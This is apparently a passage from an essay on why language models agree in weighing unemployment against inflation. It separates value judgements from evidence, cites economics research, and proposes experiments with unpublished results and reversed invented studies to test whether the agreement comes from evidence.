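Even with perfect forecasts, a central bank would have to decide how much unemployment to accept for lower inflation. Suppose economists agreed that raising interest rates would, for one year, lower inflation by one percentage point and raise unemployment by half a point. Someone who considers a point of unemployment as bad as 1.5 points of inflation would favor the rise, because the added unemployment would be as bad as only 0.75 points of inflation. Someone who accepts the same forecast but considers a point of unemployment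 as bad as 3 points of inflation would oppose it.

Money and Banking's *Thoughts on the FOMC's Monetary Policy Strategy* likewise describes the choice of an inflation target as a judgement about relative costs and benefits. Those costs and benefits also fall on different people. Kim, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Household Income Inequality and Optimal Trend Inflation*, find that income risk makes somewhat higher inflation more beneficial, especially for households that spend all they earn. The best target therefore depends on how much weight those households get.

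Evidence can inform such judgements but doesn't settle them. In the Clark Center poll on the Fed's target, Ivan Werning of MIT noted research showing that people dislike inflation more than its rational effects on their welfare can usually explain. A survey can measure that dislike, but whether a central bank should count it as a harm in itself or treat it as a misunderstanding is a question about values.

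Chupilkin's five models all gave unemployment more weight than inflation. The prompt supplied the projected outcomes, so evidence about what a policy would do can't explain why the models agreed. They could have drawn on research about how much unemployment harms people, but they would still have had to weigh those harms against the harms of inflation.

### New results and altered evidence

Researchers could test the factual part of this explanation with experiments that economists have planned but not finished, since no model could have been trained on the results. Some journals commit to publishing such studies whatever the result, which would avoid the bias against findings of no effect. Economists from both camps would first write down what they expected. Models from many developers and a separate group of economists would then read the same background material and estimate the probability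 of each possible result. If evidence explains the agreement, the models should agree with each other about as much as the economists in that group do, and should be no more likely than those economists to make the same mistakes as each other.

A second experiment would give every model a set of invented studies about an unfamiliar policy, with the findings reversed in half of the sets. Models that follow evidence should change sides when the findings are reversed. The EconCausal tests suggest that models respond to evidence, sometimes too much. When models saw a related study with a different result from the one they had to predict, their accuracy was about 11.5 points lower than when they saw no example. On politically contested findings, however, a single example did not reliably remove the models' lean, so each set would need to contain many studies.

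For the trade-off between jobs and prices, researchers would have to fix all the consequences in the prompt and ask how many percentage points of inflation would be as bad as one extra point of unemployment for a year. They would ask economists and members of the public the same question. If people's answers varied widely and those of models from different developers did not, evidence about the economy could not explain the models' agreement.
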